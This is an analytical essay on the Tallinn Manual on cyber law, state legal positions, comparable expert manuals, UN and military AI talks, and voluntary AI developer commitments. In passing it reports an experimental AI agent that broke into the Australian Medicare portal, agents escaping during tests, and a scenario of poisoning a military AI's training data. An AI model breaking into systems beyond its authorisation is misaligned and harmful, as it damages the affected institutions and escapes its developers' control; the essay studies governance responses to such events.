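Estonia's "digital embassies" show how the grading works. These are servers in other countries where the Estonian government keeps backups of vital state data. If a hostile state tampered with them in a way that stopped Estonia from carrying out government functions, most of the experts would say the attacker had violated Estonia's sovereignty, although nothing had happened on Estonian soil. A few disagreed, reasoning that sovereignty is exclusive and that, on the majority's view, one act would engage the sovereignty of both Estonia and the country that hosts the servers.

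A lawyer who cites "Tallinn" for a view on a case that divided the experts is reporting what most of 19 people thought. In the guide *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*, Jensen (2018), one of the experts, emphasizes the points on which the group disagreed.

### The third edition

In 2021 CCDCOE began a five-year project to produce a third edition, which, like the earlier ones, will not be legally binding. Schmitt is again in charge, with Marko Milanovic of the University of Reading as co-general editor. The experts are to revise the text in light of state practice, governments' official statements, the work of international organisations and scholarship. The centre also opened an online tool through which any specialist could propose changes, according to its invitation to experts.

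Work on the next edition was still under way in mid-2025, when two British-based scholars contributed material on the peaceful settlement of disputes, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025). In August 2026, with the project's five years nearly over, Just Security's biographical note *Marko Milanovic* still described the project as ongoing. The 2017 edition is therefore still current, and it predates almost all of the 37 published national positions.

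That gap matters for a book that claims to state *lex lata*, the law as it exists, rather than the law somebody would like. Boer's *Lex Lata Comes with a Date* quotes a recollection of the first project in which the question was what the law was "right now", meaning June 2012. A reader who cites Rule 4 in 2026 is citing a ten-year-old opinion. Even a rule that described the law accurately in 2016 may have been overtaken by what governments have since said and done.

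### The rule book on the shelf

Schmitt's group wrote the manual mainly for governments' legal advisers. To find out whether governments use it, Dan Efrony, formerly Israel's chief military lawyer, and Yuval Shany, a law professor in Jerusalem, studied eleven cyber operations that followed the first edition. *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (Efrony and Shany, 2018) compares the behavior of the states involved with the Tallinn rules.

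They concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the rules, and that states showed uneven interest in making the law more certain. Victims seldom used the manual's terms in their arguments, and states suspected of an attack denied it or said nothing.

The hack of Sony Pictures in late 2014, one of their cases, is typical. Intruders whom the US government linked to North Korea wiped the company's computers and leaked its emails, apparently to stop the release of a comedy about killing the North Korean leader. Schmitt argued at the time that the operation had violated American sovereignty, which would have allowed the United States to take countermeasures. President Obama called it "cyber-vandalism" and imposed sanctions. After the theft and leaking of Democratic Party emails in 2016, the United States expelled 35 Russian officials and referred to "established international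 norms of behavior" without identifying which rule Russia had broken.

In both cases the government chose retorsion, so its lawyers did not have to prove a breach and had little use for a manual on what counts as one. The finding may therefore reflect how governments prefer to respond more than what they think of the rules.

The timing of the cases also favoured a negative result. Both operations happened before the second edition came out in February 2017, and the first edition said little about operations below the threshold of force, where nearly all incidents fall. Efrony and Shany measured whether states argued from the manual in public, which is a poor guide to whether they used it in private. A foreign ministry's lawyer could consult the manual and still advise a minister to say nothing about the law, and no outside researcher would know.

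Their third finding was a forecast that a growing need for coordinated responses to cyberattacks might lead states to view the rules more favourably, since allies that act together need a shared account of what the attacker did wrong.

### What governments wrote afterwards

Since 2018, governments have written down far more of their legal views, and many have done so in response to the Tallinn experts. In a 2016 speech, Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, urged governments to state their own views, noting that interpretations by non-governmental groups might not match those of many or most states.

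Some states adopted the experts' work almost as it stood, while others rejected it. In 2019 the Dutch government generally endorsed Rule 4, on violations of sovereignty, citing it by number. The British view that no separate rule of sovereignty exists contradicts Rule 4, which all of the second group's experts had agreed to. Schmitt had predicted that any state challenging a unanimous rule would face "an uphill battle". His forecast has held up well for Rule 4. The United Kingdom challenged it in 2018, the year after publication, and eight years later few governments have openly joined the challenge.

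The law of armed conflict has its own definition of "attack", and governments are divided among the positions on it that the experts had identified. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, sets out the competing tests in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), and governments' statements can be compared with them.

| The operation is an attack if it ... | Tallinn experts | Governments |
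|---|---|---|
| is expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects | All agreed | None publicly denies it |
| disables a system so badly that somebody must replace parts | Majority | Ukraine |
| disables a system without physical damage | Minority | France |
| corrupts or destroys data while the system still works | Most did not regard data as an object | Costa Rica, and Germany by implication |

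France said in 2019 that it was departing from the experts' definition. Ukraine's recent policy paper describes the country's view as a middle position between the Tallinn majority's and a broader reading, though according to Liivoja the majority held much the same view as Ukraine. Either way, Ukraine used the experts' debate to explain its position.

Schmitt (2024) contrasts Denmark's view that data "do not in general constitute an object" with Costa Rica's view that civilian data are civilian objects. France protects content data, such as records, but judges an operation against a program by its effect on the equipment that runs it. If a belligerent deleted a city's land registry, Costa Rica would call the deletion an attack on a civilian object, but Denmark normally would not.

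NATO allies' published positions have converged enough for two researchers to describe a common baseline. Agnes Kasper, who heads CCDCOE's law branch, and Karine Veersalu, a former researcher there, found that 17 of the 32 allies had published their own positions by early 2026. Ten more were covered only by the EU's 2024 declaration, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*. Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey had published nothing. No ally asks for a new treaty. Kasper and Veersalu suggest that NATO use the positions to revise its 2020 doctrine for cyber operations, and they warn that a government's silence on a point does not mean it agrees.

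This doesn't prove that the manual caused the agreement, because Rule 69 took its test from the International Court of Justice, and governments might have taken it directly from the Court. The manual's influence is easier to see in the questions governments now answer, such as whether lost function counts as damage, whether small incidents should be counted together and which functions are inherently governmental. The experts listed those questions before most foreign ministries had considered them.

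States' behaviour during incidents has changed less. In 2022 Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran over a cyberattack that had disrupted the Albanian government's online services. This was one of the sharpest responses any state has made to a cyber operation, but Albania has still not published a legal position. It did not need one to break off relations, because doing so is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act.

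### A handbook for governments

In 2025 CCDCOE, the University of Exeter and the foreign ministries of Estonia and Japan published the *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities*. It explains how a government can work out and publish its own view of the law, whereas the Tallinn experts tell governments what the law is. Its 176 pages include a two-page checklist for officials. A British research council grant of £75,000 paid for the project, according to the University of Exeter's *New crucial guidance to empower nations to develop legal positions*.

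The team held closed meetings in Washington, Singapore and Addis Ababa with 77 officials from 46 states, more states than have ever published a position. According to ComplexDiscovery's summary, the handbook guides a ministry through securing a mandate, assembling drafters, analysing the law, consulting other departments and obtaining approval. It also discusses the purposes of a position, including telling other states where a government stands and preventing trouble.

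Talita Dias, who co-wrote the handbook, says that drafting a position is useful even if the government publishes nothing, because its departments have to agree with each other and its diplomats are better prepared. Those benefits would be hard to measure. Only five more positions appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, and a ministry needs years to draft one, so the handbook can have had little influence on them.

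CCDCOE's part in both projects creates a risk of circular evidence. A small foreign ministry with two international lawyers will naturally start from the Tallinn Manual when it drafts its position. The experts revising the manual will then count that position as a state's view that the manual's rules are correct. The best protection is for governments to give their own reasons and examples, since a position that only repeats Rule 4 adds little evidence that Rule 4 was right.

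### Whose experts?

Critics noticed early that a NATO-accredited centre had commissioned the book and that an American naval professor had edited it. Check's review of the first edition, *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Tallinn Manual's Jus ad Bellum Doctrine*, includes the phrase "a NATO-centric approach" in its title. Journalists wrongly called the book NATO doctrine, and Russian officials complained that it made cyber war respectable.

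The organisers responded by broadening participation in the second project. Its experts included Huang Zhixiong of Wuhan University in China, its peer reviewers came from every continent, and the Hague Process let governments outside NATO give their views. Schmitt also points out that the centre never tried to influence either group's conclusions.

These changes improved the book but only partly answer the objection. People who comment on a draft don't decide what it contains, and 19 people cannot represent more than 190 states. The launch events for the second edition took place in Austin, Washington, The Hague, Tallinn and Canberra. The rules on force, which Cuba, Russia and Syria dislike most, are still the work of the first group, whose members came overwhelmingly from Western countries.

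The criticism does not show that any particular rule is wrong, and a state that suspects bias still has to identify the rule it distorted. The African Union's common position treats sovereignty as a binding rule, as the Tallinn experts did, while the most prominent dissenter is the United Kingdom, a founding member of NATO.

### Restating law or making it?

Schmitt describes the manual as an objective restatement of existing law. In the same introduction he concedes that states keep most of their cyber practice secret and have said little about the law, which makes it difficult to identify any customary rule specific to cyberspace. Sceptics ask how the experts could restate law for which there was so little evidence.

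The experts held that they needed no cyber-specific rules because the general ones already apply, so they only had to apply them. This works for easy cases, such as malware that kills people, but less well where a general rule could be extended in more than one way. For example, nobody can deduce from the law on trespassing warships whether planting a back door violates sovereignty, and a group that chose an answer would be making policy, even if only in a small way. The experts often dealt with this honestly by recording their disagreements. The problem is greatest with a rule like Rule 4, where readers could mistake the group's unanimity for a consensus among states.

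Ingber (2017), in *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace*, gives a more useful account of the manual's role. An interpretation catalyst is an event that forces an institution to take a position on a legal question and shapes the position it takes. The manual's drafters disclaim any wish to drive the law, yet the Tallinn process pushed governments to consider rules they might have left alone. A ministry that has to discuss a draft rule at a scheduled meeting must decide whether it agrees. On this account, the experts influence the law mainly by choosing which questions governments have to answer and when. Governments can still reject the experts' answers, as Britain and France both did.

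States that say nothing are in a weaker position. If a court had to decide whether remote interference violates sovereignty, it would find a detailed expert text, a few dozen national positions and the joint statements of the African Union and the European Union. Governments that had neither published a position nor joined one of those statements would not legally have consented by staying silent, but the judges would have little from them to weigh against the experts' view.

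### Does clarity help the attacker?

Some officials and scholars oppose clear rules because an adversary that knows where the line is can operate just below it, while a vague line leaves the defender more options. Schmitt replied in Just Security that states are legally equal, so any freedom one state claims in a gray zone can also be used against it. He thinks clarity also deters, because a victim that can show a breach may use countermeasures, which hurt the attacker more than sanctions or expulsions do. He also expects clarity to make escalation less likely, since each side is less apt to misread the other's actions.

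Schmitt's example was Russia's interference in the 2016 American election. Lawyers could not agree on whether stealing and leaking a party's emails was coercive, which it had to be to break the rule on intervention. He argues that this doubt weakened the international reaction to Russia. A clear rule against such leaks might have made a joint response easier. It would also have restricted the United States and its allies, which may be why no government hurried to propose one.

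The manual's list of factors is open-ended, so it gives an attacker no clear line to stay within. The commentary may help an attacker more, because it shows where 19 specialists could not agree. A hostile service's lawyers could use it to find operations that a victim would struggle to condemn, such as copying data or deleting it without stopping any machine. But they could have worked this out without the manual, and the commentary also shows defending governments where publishing a position would do the most good.

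### Why other manuals caught on

Schmitt traces the Tallinn project back to the Oxford Manual of 1880, an expert manual on the law of war. The Tallinn Manual's closest models are the San Remo Manual on naval warfare and the Harvard manual on air and missile warfare. The Montreux Document on private military companies is also non-binding, but governments negotiated and endorsed it themselves.

| Text | Who wrote it | What governments did | Where it has taken hold |
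|---|---|---|---|
| San Remo Manual (1994) | Lawyers and naval officers in a personal capacity | Nothing formal | Military manuals, official inquiries |
| Montreux Document (2008) | Government delegations, with Swiss and Red Cross leadership | Endorsed it | Contracts, national laws, an industry code |
| Harvard manual (2009) | Experts convened by a Harvard research programme | Nothing formal | Scholarship, advice by military lawyers |
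| Tallinn Manual (2013, 2017) | Two groups of experts | Commented on the second edition | Legal advice, national positions |

The San Remo Manual shows that a text can succeed without any government's endorsement. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law in San Remo, Italy, convened lawyers and naval officers between 1988 and 1994 to write it. Much of the written law of naval warfare then dated from 1907, before submarines and aircraft had changed how navies fight, and the treaties of 1977 had largely left out war at sea. But the drafters had plenty of recent practice to work from, including the Falklands War and the attacks on tankers during the Iran-Iraq War.

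Navies also repeatedly face the same decisions, such as when they may stop a merchant ship or how they must declare a blockade. The British armed forces drew heavily on the manual for the naval chapter of their own handbook in 2004. When Israeli commandos boarded a flotilla bound for Gaza in 2010 and killed nine people, both the Israeli inquiry and the UN panel used the San Remo rules to judge the blockade. Despite the manual's wide acceptance, the US Navy kept its broader view of which enemy cargoes it may attack.

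The Harvard manual followed a similar method, and Yoram Dinstein led the drafting. Military lawyers consult it, but it has been less visible in official documents and public disputes. One likely reason is that it filled a smaller gap. The general treaty rules on attacks already cover bombing targets on land, which is most of what air forces do, so a government could manage without a new text. If that is right, a manual needs more than a careful process and distinguished authors to be widely used, because people must also need its answers.

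The need for the Montreux Document, which covers private military and security companies, was obvious. In September 2007 guards from the American company Blackwater shot and killed 17 civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad, and it was unclear which country's law applied to them. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross had already begun talks on such companies, and a year after the shooting 17 states, including the United States, China, Iraq and Afghanistan, endorsed the document. Nearly 60 states support it today. One part restates existing obligations, grouped by whether a state hires a company, has it operating on its territory or is its home country. The other part lists some 70 good practices, such as checking a company's record before hiring it.

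Keeping the two parts separate avoided the main problem with the Tallinn rules. Nobody could accuse the drafters of presenting good advice as law, and governments could accept the advice without conceding that it bound them. Governments could also enforce it in practice, because they were the industry's customers and licensing authorities. The talks led to an industry code of conduct in 2010, and Switzerland later made joining the code a legal duty for firms that offer security services abroad from Swiss territory. Firms that ignore this duty lose business, but states may face no such consequence for ignoring Rule 4.

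The Tallinn Manual shares some of the San Remo Manual's advantages. It has a defined readership with recurring questions, and the treaties offer little else to consult. But it lacks the body of open practice that naval lawyers could draw on, since states conduct cyber operations in secret and seldom explain them. Foreign ministries' published positions partly make up for this, and the third edition will have far more of them to use than the second did.

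State endorsement also has limits. Russia never endorsed the Montreux Document, and in the following decade the Russian company Wagner Group became the world's best-known private military force, fighting in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries.

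## What non-binding rules now cover military AI and AI developers?

The Tallinn Manual is one of many texts that describe how states or companies should behave without legally binding them. Diplomats negotiated some at the UN, companies signed others at summits, and a group of specialists is writing a manual on AI in warfare. Few of these texts deal directly with an AI agent inside someone else's network. A European code for AI developers comes closest, and although it is voluntary, it is based on a law that carries fines.

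### The eleven UN norms

In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed by consensus on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace in peacetime. The UN General Assembly then called on all member states to be guided by the agreed text. In 2021 a working group open to every member endorsed the norms again.

Several norms concern cooperation. States should help a country whose critical infrastructure is under attack if it asks, and should encourage people to report software flaws responsibly. Others restrict what states do, such as the norm against harming the emergency teams that respond to another country's cyber incidents.

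The most important restraint protects critical infrastructure, but it covers only activity contrary to a state's "obligations under international law", so a government that reads those obligations narrowly has promised little. On the British view of sovereignty, a state that shut down a foreign hospital without any coercive purpose might break neither the law nor the norm. The norm also refers to activity that "intentionally damages" infrastructure or otherwise impairs its operation, which describes sabotage better than an AI agent's mistake.

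A state that breaks only a non-binding norm has not violated international law, so the victim may protest or impose lawful sanctions but may not take countermeasures. On 23 December 2015, the day the Assembly adopted its resolution, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. A Russian expert had helped to write the norms, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. One attack does not prove the norms useless, because nobody can count the operations that governments called off because of them, but it does show that a government may feel little obligation to follow a text its own expert accepted.

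### A permanent forum

UN members now discuss the norms in the Global Mechanism, the permanent body that replaced the working group of 2021–2025. Governments run it and decide by consensus. According to the meeting summaries in UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, El Salvador's UN ambassador, Egriselda López, chaired the first substantive session in July 2026. Two thematic groups are to do the detailed work. Australia and Egypt lead the one on new threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the one on countries' capacity to protect it. Nicaragua, Venezuela and others complained that López had picked the leaders herself.

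Governments also argued about who else may attend. The forum's rules let a state object to the accreditation of an outside organisation, and states have used this power against several applicants. Defenders of these objections say they keep the discussions from becoming politicised. Excluding companies could seriously weaken the discussions of AI, because most of the public evidence about hacking agents comes from the companies that run them.

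In July, delegations including France, Japan and Brazil described AI as a force multiplier. It automates the search for software flaws, speeds up operations and lets attackers with fewer resources take part. Delegations also asked the forum not to duplicate the work of other UN processes on AI. That request makes sense for small missions with few diplomats, but the other processes hardly cover AI in cyber operations. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) explain in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the UN separates military from civilian AI. Its new 40-member scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance deal only with non-military uses, while the military talks have concentrated on weapons and targeting. A state's hacking agent is therefore a side issue in all these forums, as is a company's research agent that breaks into a foreign ministry.

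Yang (2025), in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain*, observed that the UN's cyber talks did not necessarily emphasise the impact of AI. He recommended treating AI-enabled cyber operations as one of two pillars of the law on military AI, alongside autonomous weapons. UNIDIR has begun to connect the cyber and military AI fields. Lopez Conte (2026), in *From Cyberspace to AI*, examines what negotiators on military AI can learn from the cyber talks about accountability and building confidence.

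### Resolution 79/239 and the military AI talks

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on AI in the military domain, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea. Its main legal statement is that existing international law, including the UN Charter and the law of armed conflict, governs military AI throughout its life cycle, from design to use. It sets no new rule of conduct, so a state can hardly breach it without breaching an older obligation. Such a resolution needs only a majority, which makes it easier to adopt than a UN cyber text but leaves opponents uncommitted.

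The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. Only 31 states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues infer that governments have better-developed positions on autonomous weapons than on other military AI. The states that replied listed cyber defence among the opportunities of military AI, and miscalculation and unintended escalation among its risks. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a dedicated process open to all states.

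The Assembly took a small step in that direction in December 2025, when it voted 167 to 5 to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution, voted against this one, as did Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The US delegation called the text a step down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the exchanges, held on 15–17 June 2026, were the first such gathering under UN auspices.

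The older talks on lethal autonomous weapons are no better suited to cyber operations. A group of governmental experts in Geneva has discussed these weapons since 2017 and works by consensus. In 2025 most participating states accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", though the United States denied that existing law requires either. China, Israel, Russia and the United States also wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the group's description of these weapons, while most states wanted to delete it. If the word stays, the talks are unlikely to cover an AI agent that disables a telephone network without killing anyone.

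Outside the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 80 states present signed the recommendations, according to Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. The United States and China did not sign. In Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, an analyst named Jin argues that Washington wants to avoid transparency rules and keep room for gray-zone operations. He says Beijing distrusts vague principles that could lock in the lead of the countries that moved first. This is one observer's reading, but US votes at the UN are consistent with what he says about American motives.

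### The Lieber Manual

The Lieber Institute, a law-of-war research centre at West Point, is leading work on a manual for military AI, a counterpart to the Tallinn project. Michael Schmitt, the Tallinn editor, directs it with Sean Watts. Drafting began on 15 January 2025. According to the project page, *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, the work is expected to continue into 2027. The *AI Manual Workshop Event Report* (2026) from the NUS Centre for International Law, a partner in Singapore, lists publication for 2028.

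The manual is for commanders and military lawyers. Watts told the Singapore workshop in April 2026 that specialists draft the text, editors review it and a "red team" looks for flaws in it. The directors will then consult international experts and governments. They want to record the range of reasonable legal views and say they will not create law. A state that ignored the finished manual would therefore face no consequence unless the rule it broke was already binding.

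The project began with lethal autonomous weapons and has since expanded to other military systems, including software that advises commanders. It also covers AI-enabled cyber capabilities, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *AI Law and Governance*. Partner institutions have held workshops on naval operations, state responsibility, and chemical, biological and nuclear materials, and one of them met AI companies in May 2025.

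At the Singapore workshop, speakers disagreed about how well existing law covers military AI. Huang Zhixiong, one of the Tallinn experts, argued for a binding treaty because current law leaves gaps in accountability, though he conceded that the major military powers make one unlikely. Paul Lie, a lawyer at Singapore's defence ministry speaking for himself, thought that lawyers know which law applies and struggle mainly with applying it. Samuel White, who helped to run the event, raised the case of a state secretly corrupting the training data of another country's military AI in peacetime, where the rules on sovereignty, intervention and force give only partial guidance.

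Jonathan Kwik, a member of the manual's drafting team, said that lawyers must now look beyond the moment of attack to a system's design, training and testing, because these stages shape what it will do long before a commander switches it on. Covering these stages would bring the manual closer to decisions that AI companies make, although the companies are not its audience.

### A difference of degree

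The manual's cyber section draws on the November 2025 workshop, where participants disagreed about whether AI changes cyber operations in degree or in kind. The Lieber Institute report on the workshop concludes that the change is one of degree and that existing law still applies. A panel of experts at a Washington symposium had reached much the same view two months earlier.

That conclusion is right about which rules apply, but much of this law depends on degree, so the participants who worried about the number of operations have a better case than it suggests. Scale is half of the test for an armed attack. If AI agents let a state disable fifty small systems a week, each incident belongs to the same legal category as before, but the campaign as a whole might not. The workshop noted that a commander with less time has fewer feasible precautions, so it may be reasonable to act on a machine's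 output without checking it. Faster operations can therefore also lower the standard of care without any change in the rule.

AI also revived two disputes that the Tallinn experts had left open. One is whether data can be an "object" that the law of armed conflict protects from attack. Some participants distinguished content data, such as the records used to train a model, from process data, such as the model itself. Others would protect only essential data, but critics replied that nobody could say when data stops being essential. Neither distinction fits an attack that plants a few false records in a training set, because the damage can pass from one model to the next and the corrupted records may be worthless.

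The other dispute is over when civilians lose their protection by taking a direct part in fighting. Most participants thought that a programmer who builds a hacking agent and no longer controls it has stopped taking part, like somebody who lays a roadside bomb and goes home. They split over engineers whom companies send to work beside soldiers, who could include an AI company's employees. Some thought these engineers may lose protection only while they are changing the system. Others thought they may lose it for as long as they are available to update it, which could be their whole contract.

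Participants at both events found that the private sector pays little attention to the law of war. The Lieber Institute panel pointed out that complying with this law is the state's obligation, which it cannot hand to a supplier. The panel suggested that the United States could add law-of-war requirements to its procurement rules, which already cover business ethics and security. Companies would then have a commercial reason to think about the law early in a system's development.

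### What developers have accepted

The texts for companies differ most in what stands behind them.

| Text | Who wrote it | Who accepted it | If a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Manual (2023) | Companies, researchers and civil society groups, convened by Switzerland | Nobody signs it | No formal consequence |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | The British and South Korean governments with the companies | 20 companies | Public criticism |
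| EU code of practice (2025) | Independent experts appointed by the European Commission | Most large Western developers, but not Meta | It must show in some other way that it obeys the AI Act, which carries fines |
| White House accord (September 2026) | The Trump administration with the companies | Six companies have agreed to its first deadlines | Commitments are voluntary |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | France with its partners | Six countries and ten companies | Commitments are voluntary |

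The Geneva Manual translates the UN cyber norms into advice for people outside government. The first edition covers two of the eleven norms, on supply chain security and reporting software flaws. It sets out what a manufacturer, a researcher who finds a flaw and a customer might each do, and notes where the participants disagreed. Good practice is to tell whoever can fix a flaw, privately and without delay. OpenAI waited 30 days after discovering that its model had broken into the Australian Medicare portal, then wrote to a public mailbox. But the manual was written with human researchers in mind and does not cover a company whose own software found the flaw by exploiting it.

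At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more joined later. Each promised to say which risks it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025), so eight of the 20 had missed the deadline. The policies usually include a threshold for cyberattacks, so the company tests whether its model could give an attacker substantial help.

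*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the twelve published policies against 65 criteria, many of them borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave scores from 8% to 35%. Companies have also kept some promises loosely. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without detailed safety information. Google replied that it was honouring them.

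Companies can change the policies they write for themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards, arguing that stopping would not help if its competitors carried on. But two months later it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability, which is the kind of restraint the Seoul text was meant to produce. The commitments have been weaker on accidents. Any harm from an agent that escapes during a test comes before the company decides whether to release it, and the thresholds for cyberattacks mostly concern what outsiders might do with a model.

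### The European code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the most demanding of these texts. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to draft it, and roughly a thousand participants, including companies, academics and campaigners, commented on successive drafts before publication in July 2025. The experts decided the final wording, but the Commission and the member states still had to approve the code as adequate.

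The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the AI Act binds the developers of such models whether or not they sign it. A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, or, if it refuses as Meta did, it must prove compliance another way. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

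The safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers must assess the risk that a model enables large-scale cyberattacks and the risk of losing control of it. They must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They have five days after learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if critical infrastructure suffers a serious and irreversible disruption. OpenAI took six times as long to inform Australia.

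The code might not have applied even if the breached portal had belonged to France. The AI Act covers models that a company places on the European market, and the model in the Medicare breach was experimental and never meant for release. Any report would have gone to the regulator, with no guarantee that the agency running the portal would be told promptly. The code concerns a developer's duties to the EU, so it does not settle whether any state has broken international law.

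### The accord and the Paris Call

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers AI in general, since the administration now calls all AI "super intelligence" (Arnold & Porter, November 2026, *What's In A Name?*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

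Neither date has arrived, so compliance cannot yet be judged. Much will depend on those standards, since auditors need them to assess a company. If the standards required monitoring of agents during tests, the accord would address the main failure behind the July intrusions. The promises also have a little force under American law, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives the public about its practices.

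France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) lists France and Canada among the six countries that signed, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the ten companies. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The alerts are most relevant to a break-in by an AI agent, but the text sets no deadline for sending them and no common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did the United States and China, the two countries with the strongest AI industries, whose governments have not joined the A Coruña recommendations either.

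An earlier Paris Call, from 2018, dealt with cybersecurity and attracted far more support, including from the United States in 2021. Its signatories agreed to stop private firms from hacking back for their own purposes. In August 2026 the White House authorised cyber firms to strike foreign targets. It could say that the firms would be acting for the government, which the Call's wording does not forbid. But the commitment achieves much less if a government can license firms to do what it promised to stop.

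At the A Coruña summit, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a further project for companies that sell AI to armed forces. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* will be a set of voluntary guidelines on design, data, testing and maintenance. Governments, companies and civil society groups are writing it. Microsoft and Hitachi America are among the named contributors, and others have asked to stay anonymous. Contributing does not imply endorsement or create any commitment, so a company can easily take part and later withdraw.

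### Anthropic against the Defense Department

A company can also write limits into its terms of use and contracts, but a state may not accept them. Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the department, which also had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, decided that its AI contracts should allow "any lawful use".

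The department held that elected leaders and the law determine how the armed forces operate, and that a supplier should have no veto over a mission. Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough to select and kill targets without a person involved, and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI can do with data the government is already allowed to buy.

At the end of February, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that might serve a foreign adversary, and the president told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different statute.

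Anthropic kept its limits, but they did little to restrain the government. OpenAI quickly signed its own contract and said that it had similar red lines, but it accepted use for all lawful purposes and tied its limits largely to existing law and policy. A rule that only one supplier keeps may change which model the military uses without changing what the military does. Governments can use contracts to make companies more careful about the law, as the Lieber panel suggested and as they did with private security firms, but here the government penalised a supplier for being stricter than the law required.

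The phrase "any lawful use" is especially open to interpretation in cyber operations, because governments still dispute the rules. A developer that accepts it for an offensive cyber agent in practice accepts its customer's reading of those rules.

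## Could a Tallinn-style expert process build norms for frontier AI?

In a Tallinn-style process for frontier AI, experts would agree on rules for how developers of the most capable models should behave, for instance when an agent breaks into somebody else's system, and record their disagreements in a commentary. They could begin without any government's agreement. It is less clear whether anybody would follow the rules, because the Tallinn experts were describing existing binding law, and little such law covers the conduct of AI developers.

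### Moving while governments are stuck

The UN's cyber talks show that governments can go years with little progress. RUSI's *UN Norms*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, treats the eleven norms of 2015 as the talks' high point and finds little new in the final report of 2025. One reason it gives is that no major power will renounce offensive cyber operations. Specialists who join an expert process in a personal capacity have no such operations to protect.

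Harold Koh, the former State Department legal adviser, helped start the Oxford Process, a group of international lawyers, during the Covid-19 pandemic. He told an audience at Harvard that the official groups were "all stalemated", so he and his colleagues decided to work "in a grassroots way". According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting Human Rights in the Age of AI*, the group has issued several statements on how the law protects health care, elections and infrastructure from cyber operations, each signed by more than 100 specialists.

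These statements are much quicker to write than a manual. For the third one, on elections, more than 70 lawyers, diplomats, industry representatives and computer scientists met on 20 October 2020, two weeks before the American presidential election. According to the text in Just Security, they wanted only a short list of protections everyone agreed on. Such a list leaves out the disputed points, where government lawyers most need help. Tallinn's graded commentary covers those points, but it takes years longer to write.

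Current texts on frontier AI hide many disagreements. The companies that signed the Paris Call in November 2026 promised outside testing "where appropriate", and no reader can tell what any of them meant. A Tallinn-style commentary could record, for example, that most of the experts wanted outside tests before every release and that three wanted them only for models that can hack. A company would then have to decide which view it held.

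Experts can also supply terms that legislators later adopt. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act took its definition of an AI system from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries whose AI principles are not binding. Incidents involving AI agents also need such terms. Australia's prime minister said that OpenAI's agent had "infiltrated" a government website, OpenAI wrote of actions it had not authorised, and criminal lawyers ask about unauthorised access. Each description points to a different legal consequence.

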